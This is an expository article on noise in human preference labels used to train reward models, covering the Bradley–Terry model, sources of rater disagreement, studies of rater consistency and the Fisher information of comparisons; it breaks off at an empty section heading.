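# Label noise near indifference and the collection of preference data for reward models

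## What preference labels are and where their noise comes from

A preference label records which of two responses to the same prompt a rater judged better. Developers of large language models (programs that generate text in answer to a prompt) collect these labels because many qualities they care about, such as a fitting tone or an engaging story, can't be checked against an answer key. Most people can say which of two stories they like better even if they couldn't write a good one. Developers use the labels to train a reward model, a second model that gives higher scores to responses people prefer. They then adjust the language model so that its responses score well. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

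Raters are least reliable when the two responses are almost equally good, but many methods for choosing which pairs to label select these near-ties. Whether that is a mistake depends on the kind of noise in the labels and the purpose of the reward model.

### How a preference dataset comes about

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) brought the method to modern neural networks in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They showed contractors pairs of one- to two-second video clips of simulated robots and Atari games and asked which clip was better. Contractors could also mark the clips as equally good or say they could not compare them. The researchers counted an "equally good" answer as half a vote for each clip and discarded the pairs that contractors could not compare.

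*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger operation for text. Two language models from a pool of 17 responded to each prompt, and the prompts were ones real users had sent to chatbots. Three to five raters independently judged each pair of responses on a six-step scale, from "much better" for one response to "much better" for the other, and wrote a sentence or two of justification. The scale had no midpoint, so raters could not call the responses equal, though they could reject them as invalid. More than 6,400 raters took part, and the dataset holds 40,476 pairs.

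The scale had no zero, only the values −3, −2, −1, 1, 2 and 3, but ties still appeared. For each pair, Wang and colleagues kept the three ratings that agreed best, dropped the pair if those three still lay more than two points apart, and rounded their average to a whole number. A rounded average of zero can therefore only occur when two raters call one response "slightly better" and the third says the same of the other. The team left those pairs out of reward-model training. The number of near-ties also seems to depend on who does the rating. The multilingual ratings, which came from a different vendor, cluster around zero, while the rest peak at "better" on either side. The team suspects that either the vendor's habits or easier prompts explain the difference.

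Most datasets have far fewer comparisons per response than this. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, point out that a typical response is compared with only one other response, and only once. A single comparison doesn't show how a second rater would have decided, or how the same rater would have decided on another day.

### From labels to scores

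A reward model usually starts life as a language model. Developers add a small layer that turns the model's internal representation of a prompt and response into a single number, the score r. Write Δ for the reward difference, the score of the first response minus that of the second. The usual link between scores and labels is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives every item a positive strength, and an item wins a comparison with a probability equal to its share of the two strengths. With strength written as e^r this becomes

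P(first response chosen) = e^(r₁) / (e^(r₁) + e^(r₂)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ)) = σ(Δ).

The model's prediction depends only on the reward difference Δ, so adding the same constant to every score does not change it. σ(Δ) equals one half exactly when Δ = 0. The model predicts that the rater will pick the first response on one side of that point and the second on the other, so the decision boundary is the set of pairs whose reward difference is zero.

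Training looks for the scores that make the observed labels most probable. For one label the loss, the quantity to be minimised, is

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected).

If the model scores the two responses equally, the loss is log 2, about 0.69, whichever the rater chose. The loss is 0.05 if the model scores the chosen response 3 points higher than the other, and 3.05 if 3 points lower. Labels that contradict a large score difference therefore affect training most. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that reward models are most commonly trained for a single pass over the data, to avoid overfitting.

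Under the Bradley–Terry assumption, preference labels can determine the size of a reward difference Δ only if they contain some noise. Suppose 60 of 100 raters prefer the first response. The average loss is then lowest at σ(Δ) = 0.6, which means Δ = log(60/40), or about 0.41. If all 100 raters had agreed, the loss would keep falling as Δ grew, so the labels on that pair would fix the order of the responses but put no upper limit on Δ.

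The table shows how much noise the model predicts. The last column adds Christiano and colleagues' assumption that raters answer at random 10 per cent of the time.

| Reward difference Δ | Less good response chosen, Bradley–Terry alone | The same with 10% random answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% (neither is less good) | 50% |
| 0.1 | 47.5% | 47.8% |
| 0.5 | 37.8% | 39.0% |
| 1 | 26.9% | 29.2% |
| 2 | 11.9% | 15.7% |
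| 3 | 4.7% | 9.3% |

### Four sources of noise

A rater who usually prefers warmth is comparing two drafts of an email that turns down an invitation, one a little warmer and the other a little shorter. The rater may pick the warm draft on Monday and the short one on Thursday. This is choice noise, randomness that grows as the reward difference shrinks, and the Bradley–Terry model describes it. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) sets the amount of this noise with a parameter ω. The rater chooses the first response with probability σ(Δ/ω), where Δ is the reward difference. At small ω the rater wavers only on the closest pairs, and as ω increases, the answers become nearly random on most pairs.

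Choice noise also occurs within individual people. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged some pairs a second time after three days. They preferred the same response in 68.0 per cent of 75 comparisons, and in only 17 of the 29 where their first answer had been "slightly better". The sample is very small, and some of the changes may be moves to "about the same", which the scale offered, rather than reversals.

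When responses are close in quality, careful raters can still mislabel many pairs, so an error rate of a third may reflect only how close the responses were. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reports a simulation that drew 300,000 labels from the Bradley–Terry model, of which 33.6 per cent differed from their noiseless counterparts. Sun and colleagues calculate that if the quality of responses from one language model is normally distributed with a standard deviation of one unit of reward, raters label about 67.5 per cent of pairs correctly. With ten times the variance, the share rises to 84.3 per cent.

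Flip noise occurs when a rater accidentally selects the response they did not prefer, which happens with some fixed probability ε. The statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) takes its running example from PRISM, a public dataset of human feedback on language models. The example is a pair of responses to a question about who the president of South Africa is. One names Jacob Zuma, and the other names Cyril Ramaphosa and advises checking a recent source. The rater preferred the Ramaphosa answer. Another rater with the same opinion might click on the wrong box, and this mistake is about as likely here as on a pair of near-identical emails.

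The Bradley–Terry model can't account for mistakes that persist when Δ is large, because its error probability falls towards zero as Δ grows. Christiano and colleagues gave this as their reason for assuming that labellers answer at random 10 per cent of the time. A random answer is right half the time, so their assumption amounts to ε = 5 per cent. As the table shows, such mistakes roughly double the share of wrong labels at Δ = 3, but raise it by only a quarter of a percentage point at Δ = 0.1, where a label is already nearly a coin toss.

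A rater may be unable to tell which of two summaries of the same news article is better if the only difference is that one uses "but" where the other uses "however". *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (Benavoli and Azzimonti, 2026) describes a rule for such cases that the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed in 1956. Under this rule, a person prefers one option only if its utility exceeds the other's by more than a threshold δ, the just noticeable difference, and otherwise reports no difference.

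Under this rule, indifference is not transitive. If δ = 0.5 and three summaries are worth 0, 0.4 and 0.8, the rater cannot tell the first from the second or the second from the third, but does prefer the third to the first. The rule also conflicts with the Bradley–Terry model, under which the worse summary in either of those close pairs wins 40 per cent of the time. A rater with a threshold who is forced to choose might pick the worse one half the time, or always take the one on the left. When the difference in value exceeds δ, the same rater never errs. Repeated labels would eventually reveal the 60 to 40 split under Bradley–Terry, but they cannot reveal an order that a rater with a threshold does not perceive.

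The remaining source of noise is stable disagreement between raters. For example, a prompt might ask how to sort a list in Python, and one response gives a single line of code while the other gives a page of explanation. An experienced programmer consistently prefers the single line, and a beginner consistently prefers the page. Neither is unsure or has made a mistake, but with equal numbers of both, the votes split evenly and the pair looks like a tie.

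Sun and colleagues show that the Bradley–Terry model can arise even when each rater always gives the same answer to the same pair. Each rater adds a personal bias to the true rewards, and the randomness comes from which rater is assigned the pair. But the difference between a rater's biases on the two responses must then follow the same logistic distribution on every pair, independently of all other pairs. The programmer's taste for brevity doesn't meet this condition, because it recurs on every question about code.

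Disagreement among raters distorts the fitted scores. If half the raters have a reward difference of 3 and the other half −1, the average is 1, but about 61 per cent of labels favour the first response and the fitted difference is 0.45. Liu and colleagues argue that someone has to decide beforehand whether the reward model should estimate an average utility, a subgroup's utility, or a separate one for each person. Collecting more labels does not settle that choice. In early experiments for *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), mixing pairs with opposite preferences led reward models to pick up irrelevant cues such as text format.

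A single label doesn't show which source of noise affected it, and researchers often group the sources together. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) lists fatigue, subjectivity and ambiguity as causes of "annotation errors". Simulations can separate the sources because the experimenter controls them. In *B-Pref*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) built an artificial rater that first checks whether two options are close enough to call equal, then draws a Bradley–Terry choice, then reverses it with probability ε. Separating the sources is much harder with real labels. *PLC-DPO* (2026) presents a training method that separately estimates how likely a label is to be flipped and how likely the pair is to be a tie. Its test data included MultiPref, in which two experts and two crowdworkers judged each pair (*ResponseRank*, 2025). The mean tie estimate was 0.081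 on unanimous pairs, 0.090 on pairs where raters diverged and 0.100 where most of them reported a tie. These differences are small, and the estimate rises with disagreement as well as indifference.

### Order and size

One goal in training a reward model is to order every pair correctly, so that the better response always scores higher. Sun and colleagues argue that this is enough for many uses, because stretching or squeezing the scores doesn't change the ranking. For example, a developer who generates a hundred responses and keeps the one with the top score needs only the ranking.

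The other aim is to estimate how large the reward differences are, which matters when the scores are used to train the language model. The usual training objective rewards high scores and penalises drift from the original model, with a weight τ on the penalty. In the solution that Liu and colleagues derive, training multiplies the odds of producing one response over another by e^(Δ/τ), where Δ is the difference between their rewards. With τ = 1, a difference of 0.5 multiplies the odds by 1.6 and a difference of 2 multiplies them by 7.4. Two reward models with identical rankings can therefore produce language models that behave quite differently.

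Im and Li measure success by the share of pairs in the right order, so misordering a near-tie counts as much as misordering a pair whose responses differ greatly in quality. If we instead measure success by the quality of the response a user ends up with, misordering a near-tie makes almost no difference.

### Choosing which pairs to label

Human judgments are expensive, so developers want to pay only for the useful ones. In active learning, an algorithm chooses which items people label next. It fits a reward model to the labels collected so far, scores a large pool of unlabelled pairs, sends the most promising ones to raters, and repeats. The simplest rule, uncertainty sampling, selects the pairs whose predicted preference probability is closest to one half. Under the Bradley–Terry model, these are the pairs whose estimated Δ is closest to zero.

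A prediction near one half can mean either that the model does not yet know which response is better or that the responses are equally good. Some methods try to distinguish these cases by training several reward models. If two models give the first response a 95 per cent chance of being preferred and two give it 5 per cent, the average is 50 per cent, the same as if all four had given it 50 per cent, but a label is likely to settle which response is better only when the models disagree. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) takes this approach, selecting pairs on which each model is confident but the models disagree. Christiano and colleagues had earlier selected clips by how much their models' predictions varied, and found that this made the results worse in some tasks.

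The central question is whether near-ties are the most or the least worthwhile pairs to label, and there are respectable arguments on both sides. Liu and colleagues note that a comparison with a nearly certain outcome adds little Fisher information, a measure of how precisely a label determines a model's parameters. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that labels on pairs that are too similar may become noisy and expensive. Sun and colleagues' results support both sides. Their error bound for reward differences favours pairs that are relatively close in reward, but their analysis of raters favours pairs that are far apart, because raters label those correctly more often.

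## Measurements of disagreement among human raters

Two people who judge the same pair of responses agree more often than the 50 per cent expected from guessing, though not by a wide margin. In *Same Words, Different Judgments*, Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026) list agreement rates from earlier datasets: 73 to 77 per cent for text summaries (Stiennon et al., 2020), 63 per cent for helpful and harmless dialogues (Bai et al., 2022), and 60 per cent for music clips (Cideron et al., 2024). Broukhim and colleagues warn against comparing such rates directly across studies.

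The same agreement rate can have different causes. Two raters would agree on about 75 per cent of pairs, on average, if half the pairs had an obvious winner and raters chose at random on the rest. They would agree about as often if every rater clicked the wrong box about 15 per cent of the time, on easy and hard pairs alike, or if nobody made mistakes but about 15 per cent of raters reliably wanted the opposite of what the others wanted. In the first case, raters need a way to report a tie. In the second, their work needs checking. In the third, developers need to either train a separate reward model for the minority or decide to overrule it.

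### Pairs with several raters

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, obtained the individual judgments behind two datasets whose creators had released only combined labels. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four raters each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs with three to five raters each. HelpSteer2's raters scored each response from 1 to 5, so the team inferred preferences from the difference between the two scores. They measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which is 0 at chance level and 1 for complete agreement, and penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Kappa was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2.

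Raters disagreed about which response was better on 39 per cent of MultiPref pairs and 24 per cent of HelpSteer2 pairs. These counts include only pairs on which at least one rater reported more than a slight preference. Raters reported strong preferences in opposite directions on 11 per cent of all MultiPref pairs and 15 per cent of all HelpSteer2 pairs. Even if the votes on such a pair split evenly, the raters with strong preferences did not see it as a near-tie.

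To measure how much additional raters help, Broukhim and colleagues took 100 prompts from PRISM, each with two responses, and had 94 people in the United States score the responses to 20 prompts each on a scale from 1 to 100. About half of the participants read the responses, while the others heard a synthetic voice speak them. The intraclass correlation is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from the responses and not from the raters or chance. For a single rater, it was 0.24 for text and 0.31 for audio.

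If one score has reliability ρ, the average of k scores has reliability

kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

With about nine raters, this gives 0.74 for text and 0.81 for audio, a difference that could be due to chance. By the same formula, text would need about 13 raters to reach 0.80. These figures are for scores of single responses, but a preference label depends on the difference between two responses, so nine raters may still be too few to order a pair of similar quality.

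### Agreement and the size of the quality gap

Under the Bradley–Terry model, agreement should fall as the responses get closer in quality. Testing this requires a measure of the quality gap that doesn't come from the same votes, so Broukhim and colleagues had GPT-4o score every response ten times. One person's ratings picked the same winner as the full panel 76 to 78 per cent of the time on the prompts where GPT-4o's average scores differed most, and 49 to 52 per cent of the time where they differed least. When the scores are that close, a single label therefore gives almost no information about which response the full panel prefers.

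The relationship is weaker when all prompts are included. The rank correlation between the language model's gap and the raters' agreement was then 0.38 for text and 0.23 for audio. Raters with steady but opposite tastes also disagree with each other, so falling agreement does not prove that individual raters are inconsistent.

Judgments of close pairs also depend on whether people read or hear the responses. The readers' panel and the listeners' panel preferred the same response on only 53 of the 100 prompts, although the words were identical. Agreement rose when the researchers kept only the pairs with clearer winners. Participants also scored the response presented second slightly higher. Adding more raters would not remove this order effect unless the order varied between them.

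Participants scored both responses and could also report a tie. When they reported a tie, their two scores differed by only 3 to 4 points on average. When they named a winner, the median difference was 34 points for readers and 20 for listeners. People seem to report ties only when the difference is very small, which is consistent with Luce's threshold rule, but a difference large enough for a listener to name a winner may not be large enough for a reader.

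*Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (Pang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that in about half of the roughly 61,000 pairs in UltraFeedback, the two responses' scores differed by less than 1.0 on a scale from 1 to 10. Language models had assigned the scores. The share was about the same in a dataset of 7,000 pairs from Argilla. In UltraFeedback, 7,387 pairs, or about 12 per cent, had a gap below 0.5.

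Pairs with a small score gap are therefore common, but no person rated these responses as equal. GPT-4o's gaps correlate only loosely with human agreement, so human readers would probably see a clear winner in some of these pairs. The share of small-gap pairs would also change if the builders paired responses differently, for instance by always matching a strong model with a weak one.

### Reasons for disagreement

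Zhang and colleagues also tried to find out why raters disagreed. They read 100 disputed pairs from each dataset to make a list of causes, and three of them then classified 50 new pairs from each. A pair could have several causes.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
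| Taste, for example in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Technical depth | 10% | 10% |
| Two refusals worded differently | 20% | 0% |

One disputed prompt was about whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and the two responses were 356 and 53 words long. The team concludes that more than 75 per cent of the disagreements involve factors such as length, complexity or an unclear prompt, and that most of the disagreements reflect individual preferences rather than mistakes.

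That conclusion may be too strong. The researchers inferred the causes from the responses without asking the raters, and a difference in length is easy to see whether or not it influenced anyone. Their classifications agreed only moderately (kappa of 0.59 and 0.58). A rater who chose the short answer might also choose the long one next week, in which case the disagreement is about length but isn't a stable difference in taste. The pairs where raters strongly preferred opposite answers are better evidence, since raters choosing at random have little reason to report a strong preference.

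### Asking the same person again

Asking the same person twice is the most direct test of whether a preference is stable. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) searched the PRISM dataset for cases where a participant had by chance rated nearly the same prompt and response more than once, on a scale from 1 to 100. In 136 of 683 such comparisons (19.9 per cent), the two scores differed by at least 15 points.

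They also report that the median PRISM participant gave conflicting scores on 56.4 per cent of similar pairs. An appendix gives a similar rate, 54.9 per cent, for a much larger pool of 43,933 pairs. I would treat the higher figures with caution because the matching relied on prompt similarity, and PRISM participants rated several models' responses to the same prompt.

 The larger pool may therefore include different answers to one question, and a person who scores those differently is not being inconsistent.

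In the 44 clearest cases, the same person gave different scores to an identical prompt and response. One participant scored a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave a neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model 87 points and later 54. Ghafouri and colleagues attributed 25 of the 44 cases to the lack of a real preference, 14 to a judgment made up on the spot, and 4 to task confusion or careless reading. In the terms used here, most of these cases look like indifference or choice noise, and few look like mistakes. But the team classified the cases by their content, so a changed score for a greeting almost automatically counted as a missing preference. They also selected the cases for score differences of 15 points or more, so they can't be used to estimate how often people change their minds.

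In the second dataset, PluriHarms, 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. The dataset contains no exact repeats, so the researchers compared prompts that made the same request in different words. A rater's two scores were within 15 points of each other in 70.8 per cent of 281 comparisons and more than 30 points apart in 16.7 per cent. One rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version. The comparisons covered only three pairs of prompts, which a single researcher had judged to be equivalent.

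For each rater and each theme, such as privacy or self-harm, Ghafouri and colleagues divided the variation in the rater's scores on that theme by the variation in random sets of the same rater's scores. They call a high ratio inconsistency. Raters below the median ratio scored prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average than those above it. The researchers then simulated panels of five raters who decide by majority whether a prompt is harmful, with the cutoff at 50 points. They report that filtering out the inconsistent raters changes the majority label on 18.6 per cent of prompts, which is the paper's best-known result.

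If inconsistent raters tend to be lenient, collecting more labels from the same mix of people won't cancel the effect. But the ratio compares scores for different prompts on one theme, not repeated scores for the same prompt. A rater who finds one privacy question harmless and another alarming gets a high ratio for distinguishing between them. Any smaller pool would also change some labels, because a prompt with an average near 50 can fall on either side. Panels from the more consistent half changed the label on 17 prompts, and panels from the less consistent half changed it on 11. A randomly chosen half would have been a useful comparison.

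Screening raters in advance would probably do little to reduce inconsistency. Age, education, politics and the other traits that Ghafouri and colleagues tested predicted almost none of it. In their statistical model, the theme of the prompt accounted for over four times as much variance as the rater's identity (0.036 against 0.008). They leave open whether filtering raters would improve a reward model.

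### Noise rates that software estimates

Most datasets have no repeated labels, so some researchers estimate the error rate from the labels they have. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* gives such estimates for five datasets and proposes a training method that discards suspect labels.

| Dataset | Who gave the labels | Samples | Flagged as suspect |
|---|---|---|---|
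| SHP | People | 355,456 | 47.77% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 321,600 | 38.97% |
| UltraFeedback | Language models | 97,816 | 6.09% |
| HelpSteer | People | 28,264 | 3.58% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and language models | 118,251 | 1.44% |

The flags come from Cleanlab, a software library. It compares each label with the prediction of a classifier that was not trained on that label, and flags the label if the classifier predicts a different one with high confidence. No second person looked at the responses. A flag can result from a mistake by either the rater or the classifier.

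The two highest rates are doubtful. A classifier that had learned nothing would contradict about half of a set of evenly divided labels, however careful the raters were, and SHP's rate of 47.77 per cent is close to that. The rate for HH-RLHF, the dialogues of Bai and colleagues, can be roughly checked against how often raters agree. If raters independently mislabelled 39 per cent of pairs, two of them would agree only 0.61² + 0.39² = 52 per cent of the time, well below the 63 per cent that Broukhim and colleagues quote. Raters with that error rate could agree 63 per cent of the time only if they tended to make the same errors.

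Differences between the datasets probably explain much of the spread. The method scores one response at a time. In its training experiments, the paper split HelpSteer's helpfulness scores and PKU-SafeRLHF's severity levels into two classes, above the median or not. A classifier may be able to tell fairly easily from the text whether a response is severely harmful, which would keep the number of flags low. HH-RLHF and SHP instead record choices between two responses. If the researchers split these pairs too, a good response that lost to a better one would be correctly labeled "rejected", but a classifier that sees it alone might well predict the opposite.

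A low estimated rate, such as the 3.58 per cent for HelpSteer, is weak evidence that raters agree. In its successor, HelpSteer2, raters diverged on 24 per cent of pairs. The two figures don't contradict each other, because they come from different datasets and measure different things.

### Labels that contradict a task reward

In simulated control tasks, researchers can compare human labels with a reward written by a programmer. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (Yang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) does this for two datasets from Adroit, in which people compared short segments of a simulated robot hand manipulating a pen. Their labels contradicted the task reward 60 per cent of the time in one dataset and 55 per cent in the other. The paper describes the labels as exceptionally noisy.

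Raters who chose at random would contradict the reward about half the time, so random noise can't explain a rate above 50 per cent unless the number of labels is small. If there were enough labels to rule out chance, people were systematically preferring segments with less reward. They may have judged something else, such as whether the hand looked in control of the pen.

The training results also suggest that the labels were not mostly wrong. Policies that Yang and colleagues trained on these labels reached returns of 70.2 and 89.0 on the two tasks, and an older method called DPPO reached 76.3 and 75.1. If the labels had favoured behaviour that led away from the goal, training on them should have made the hand perform worse. People's judgments may track eventual success better than the reward collected during a short segment does, or the labels may have mattered little because the training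 also includes a term for imitating the recorded behaviour. In either case, the 60 per cent figure is the rate at which human judgments disagreed with a formula, and it is an error rate only if the formula is right.

### What repeated labels can separate

According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), researchers can usually see the prompt, the responses and one label, often with a time stamp, but can't rely on having rater identities. Unlike a single label, repeated labels can distinguish mistakes, random choices and minority preferences, as the three explanations for a 75 per cent agreement rate illustrate.

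| Explanation | Many people judge each pair | One person judges each pair twice |
|---|---|---|
| Coin tosses on half the pairs | Unanimous on half the pairs, 50–50 on the rest | Same answer 75% of the time |
| Wrong clicks at a fixed rate | About 85–15 on every pair | Same answer 75% of the time |
| A minority with opposite taste | About 85–15 on every pair | Same answer every time |

Comparing labels from different people can help distinguish near-indifferent choices from mistaken clicks, but distinguishing mistaken clicks from minority preferences requires asking the same people again. The 68 per cent self-agreement in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* is not far above the 63 per cent agreement between different people in HH-RLHF. If both figures came from the same pairs, they would suggest that much of the disagreement between people comes from individuals answering inconsistently. However,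 the figures come from different tasks, and the first is based on only 75 comparisons.

Showing a rater the same comparison twice doesn't catch every problem. A rater who wrongly believes that Jacob Zuma is still president will make the same mistake both times. A rater who can't tell two summaries apart and always clicks on the left will look perfectly consistent, unless the second showing swaps the sides. Ghafouri and colleagues add that two raters may each apply a steady but different meaning of "helpful", and consistency checks won't reveal this difference.

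One recommendation is to repeat 5 to 8 per cent of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat. In the example given, repeating 5 per cent of 10,000 judgments at $0.50 each adds $250 to a budget of $5,000. That is enough to find raters who answer at random, but identifying the pairs that nobody can judge reliably would take several labels on each pair.

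## How much one comparison reveals about the reward

A label on one pair of responses can be hundreds of times as informative for a reward model as a label on another, even when raters are equally undecided about both pairs. Fisher information measures how informative a label is by how much its probability changes when the model's parameters change slightly.

### The information in a single label

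Suppose a reward model describes each response by a list of numbers, its features, and computes the score as a weighted sum of them. In a neural network, the last layer does this with features that the earlier layers produce. Write θ for the weights and x for the features of the first response minus those of the second. The reward difference is then Δ = θ·x, and under the Bradley–Terry model the rater chooses the first response with probability p = σ(Δ). Let y be 1 if the rater does so and 0 otherwise. The log-probability of the label is

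y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p).

The slope of σ at Δ is p(1 − p), so the derivative with respect to θ simplifies to (y − p)x. The Fisher information is the average of this derivative multiplied by itself. The average of (y − p)² is the variance of the label, p(1 − p), which gives

I(θ) = p(1 − p) · x xᵀ.

The matrix for a set of labels is the sum of the matrices for the individual labels. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025) point out in *Reviving The Classics* that, with many labels, the inverse of this sum approximates the covariance matrix of the estimated weights.

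The factor x xᵀ, the outer product of the feature difference with itself, depends only on how the two responses differ. If they are equally long, the label gives no information about the weight on length. Doubling every feature difference at the same p quadruples the information. The factor p(1 − p) measures how unpredictable the label is. It is 0.25 at a tie and 0.045 at Δ = 3, where the better response is chosen 95 per cent of the time. Shen and colleagues compare such a pair to a chess game between a world champion and a beginner, which shows little about how good either player is.

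### Near-ties between different responses and between near-copies

How informative a pair is depends on the length of its feature difference as well as on p(1 − p). The common claim that near-ties are the most informative pairs is based only on p(1 − p). It holds when the feature differences all have the same length, but in real pairs the lengths vary.

In the earlier example of two email drafts, suppose the features are warmth and brevity, each with a weight of 1. If one draft is 2 points warmer and the other is 2 points briefer, Δ = 0, and the information along the direction in which they differ is 0.25 × (2² + 2²) = 2. If the drafts are instead near-copies that differ by 0.1 points on each feature, in opposite directions, Δ is still 0, but the information is 0.25 × (0.1² + 0.1²) = 0.005. It would take 400 labels on the near-copies to match one label on the first pair. Uncertainty sampling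 ranks the two pairs equally, because p is one half for both.

The label on the first pair helps show how much brevity the rater would give up for a point of warmth. It can't show whether both weights are 1 or both are 3, because the drafts tie in either case. The developer can learn that only from a pair in which one draft is better overall.

If pairs differ along one direction only, by a distance d, and w is the weight along that direction, then Δ = wd and the information about w is d²p(1 − p), or Δ²p(1 − p)/w². Since w is the same for all these pairs, the information is proportional to Δ²p(1 − p). This is zero at a tie, where the responses have identical features, and it shrinks again when Δ is so large that the outcome is nearly certain. The information is greatest where Δ(2p − 1) = 2, which gives |Δ| ≈ 2.4. At that difference, raters choose the better response about 92 per cent of the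 time.

Statisticians know this result from drug trials. Vågerö and Sundberg (2004), in *Logistic regression in three-point designs*, consider a trial with three doses, where half the patients respond to the middle one. The steepness of the response curve is easiest to estimate if 8.3 per cent of patients respond to the low dose and 91.7 per cent to the high one. Doses near the middle are best for locating the centre of the curve. A D-optimal design balances these two aims, with response rates of 13.6 and 86.4 per cent on the outer doses, which correspond to Δ = ±1.85.

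In the Bradley–Terry model, the centre of the preference curve doesn't need to be estimated, because two identical responses must split the votes evenly. Labels on near-copies therefore provide almost no information, except perhaps about whether labellers tend to favour the response shown second.

With many features, both effects operate at once. Any feature difference x has a part parallel to θ, whose length is Δ divided by the length of θ, and a part perpendicular to θ. The parallel part gives information about the length of θ, and therefore about the size of reward differences. The perpendicular part gives information about the direction of θ, which alone determines how the model orders every pair. A developer who only needs the right order should look for near-ties between very different responses. One who also needs the sizes should add clearer pairs, with Δ around 2.4.

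Classical designs for comparison experiments assume that people are indifferent between all options. Every choice probability p is then one half, and only the feature differences affect how much a comparison reveals, as *Optimal 2^K Paired Comparison Designs for Third-Order Interactions* (2019) explains. This is a reasonable starting point before any labels have been collected, but a poor one if the rewards turn out to be widely spread, because the design then favours pairs with obvious winners.

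Without that assumption, the formula needs a value of p, which depends on the weights being estimated from the labels. Algorithms usually insert the current estimate, which can be misleading early on. *Asking Easy Questions* (2019), on robots that learn from people's choices, instead takes the robot's uncertainty about the answer and subtracts the uncertainty the person would have when answering. By this measure, a label provides 0.71 bits when half the robot's models predict 95 per cent and half predict 5 per cent, and none when they all predict 50 per cent.

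### Measuring a gap and finding the better response

High Fisher information at Δ = 0 doesn't mean that a label shows which response is better. Suppose 100 people judge one pair, and the developer estimates Δ from those votes alone. At a tie the standard error is 1/√(100 × 0.25) = 0.2, so the votes can't distinguish a difference of 0.1 from one of −0.1. At Δ = 3 the standard error is larger, about 0.47, but the votes still show clearly which response is better.

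*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) explains that close to p = 0.5, the evidence each judgment gives about which option is better grows with (p − ½)². A majority vote is right 95 per cent of the time with 11 labels at Δ = 1, but needs about 1,100 at Δ = 0.1. A reward model often needs fewer labels per pair because it shares its weights across pairs. Labels on very different emails may fix the weights for warmth and brevity precisely enough for the model to order two near-copies that raters could hardly rank themselves.

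### Flip noise

Now suppose raters also click the wrong box with probability ε. The probability of recording the first response as preferred becomes

p̃ = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) = (1 − 2ε)p + ε.

The information in a yes-or-no outcome is the squared slope of its probability divided by its variance. The slope of p̃ with respect to Δ is (1 − 2ε)p(1 − p), so

I_flip(θ) = (1 − 2ε)² · [p(1 − p)]² / [p̃(1 − p̃)] · x xᵀ.

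Xu, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *COACT*, derive this expression for a system that mixes labels from people and AI. Dividing it by the information without flips gives the share that survives:

(1 − 2ε)² · p(1 − p) / [p̃(1 − p̃)].

With ε = 0.1, the factor (1 − 2ε)² is 0.64 for every pair. The other factor, the label's variance without flips divided by its variance with flips, is 1 at a tie, so flips remove 36 per cent of the information there. This ratio is smaller on clear pairs, because flips make a predictable label less predictable. At Δ = 3, flips raise the variance from 0.045 to 0.119, so the ratio is 0.38. That leaves 0.64 × 0.38 = 0.24 of the information, a loss of about 76 per cent.

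The size of a large gap can be inferred from how often raters choose the worse response. At Δ = 3, when 10 per cent of labels are flipped, about 69 per cent of the labels that favour the worse response are wrong clicks, so the frequency of such labels reveals little about the rater's actual preferences. At a tie, only one label in ten is a wrong click, whichever response it favours.

The table gives the information per label. The "fixed distance" columns use pairs whose feature difference always has length 1. The "one direction" columns use pairs that differ along a single direction with a weight of 1, so Δ grows with the distance.

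| Δ | Fixed distance, no flips | Fixed distance, 10% flips | Share lost to flips | One direction, no flips | One direction, 10% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.250 | 0.160 | 36% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.235 | 0.147 | 37% | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0.197 | 0.115 | 42% | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 0.105 | 0.045 | 57% | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 0.045 | 0.011 | 76% | 0.41 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.002 | 89% | 0.28 | 0.03 |

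Label flips strengthen the case for labelling close pairs. When only the reward gap varies, they lower the most informative gap from 2.4 to about 1.8.

Xu and colleagues' lemma is weaker than their derivation. It limits the surviving information to (1 − 2ε)² of the original, but they treat this upper limit as the exact value when they compute an effective sample size. By that calculation, 1,000 labels with 10 per cent flips are equivalent to 640 clean ones. This would be right if every pair were a tie, but at Δ = 3 the same labels are equivalent to only about 243. Their conclusion that noisy labels add some information when ε is below one half still holds, but the benefit is smaller than their formula suggests.

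### Raters with a threshold

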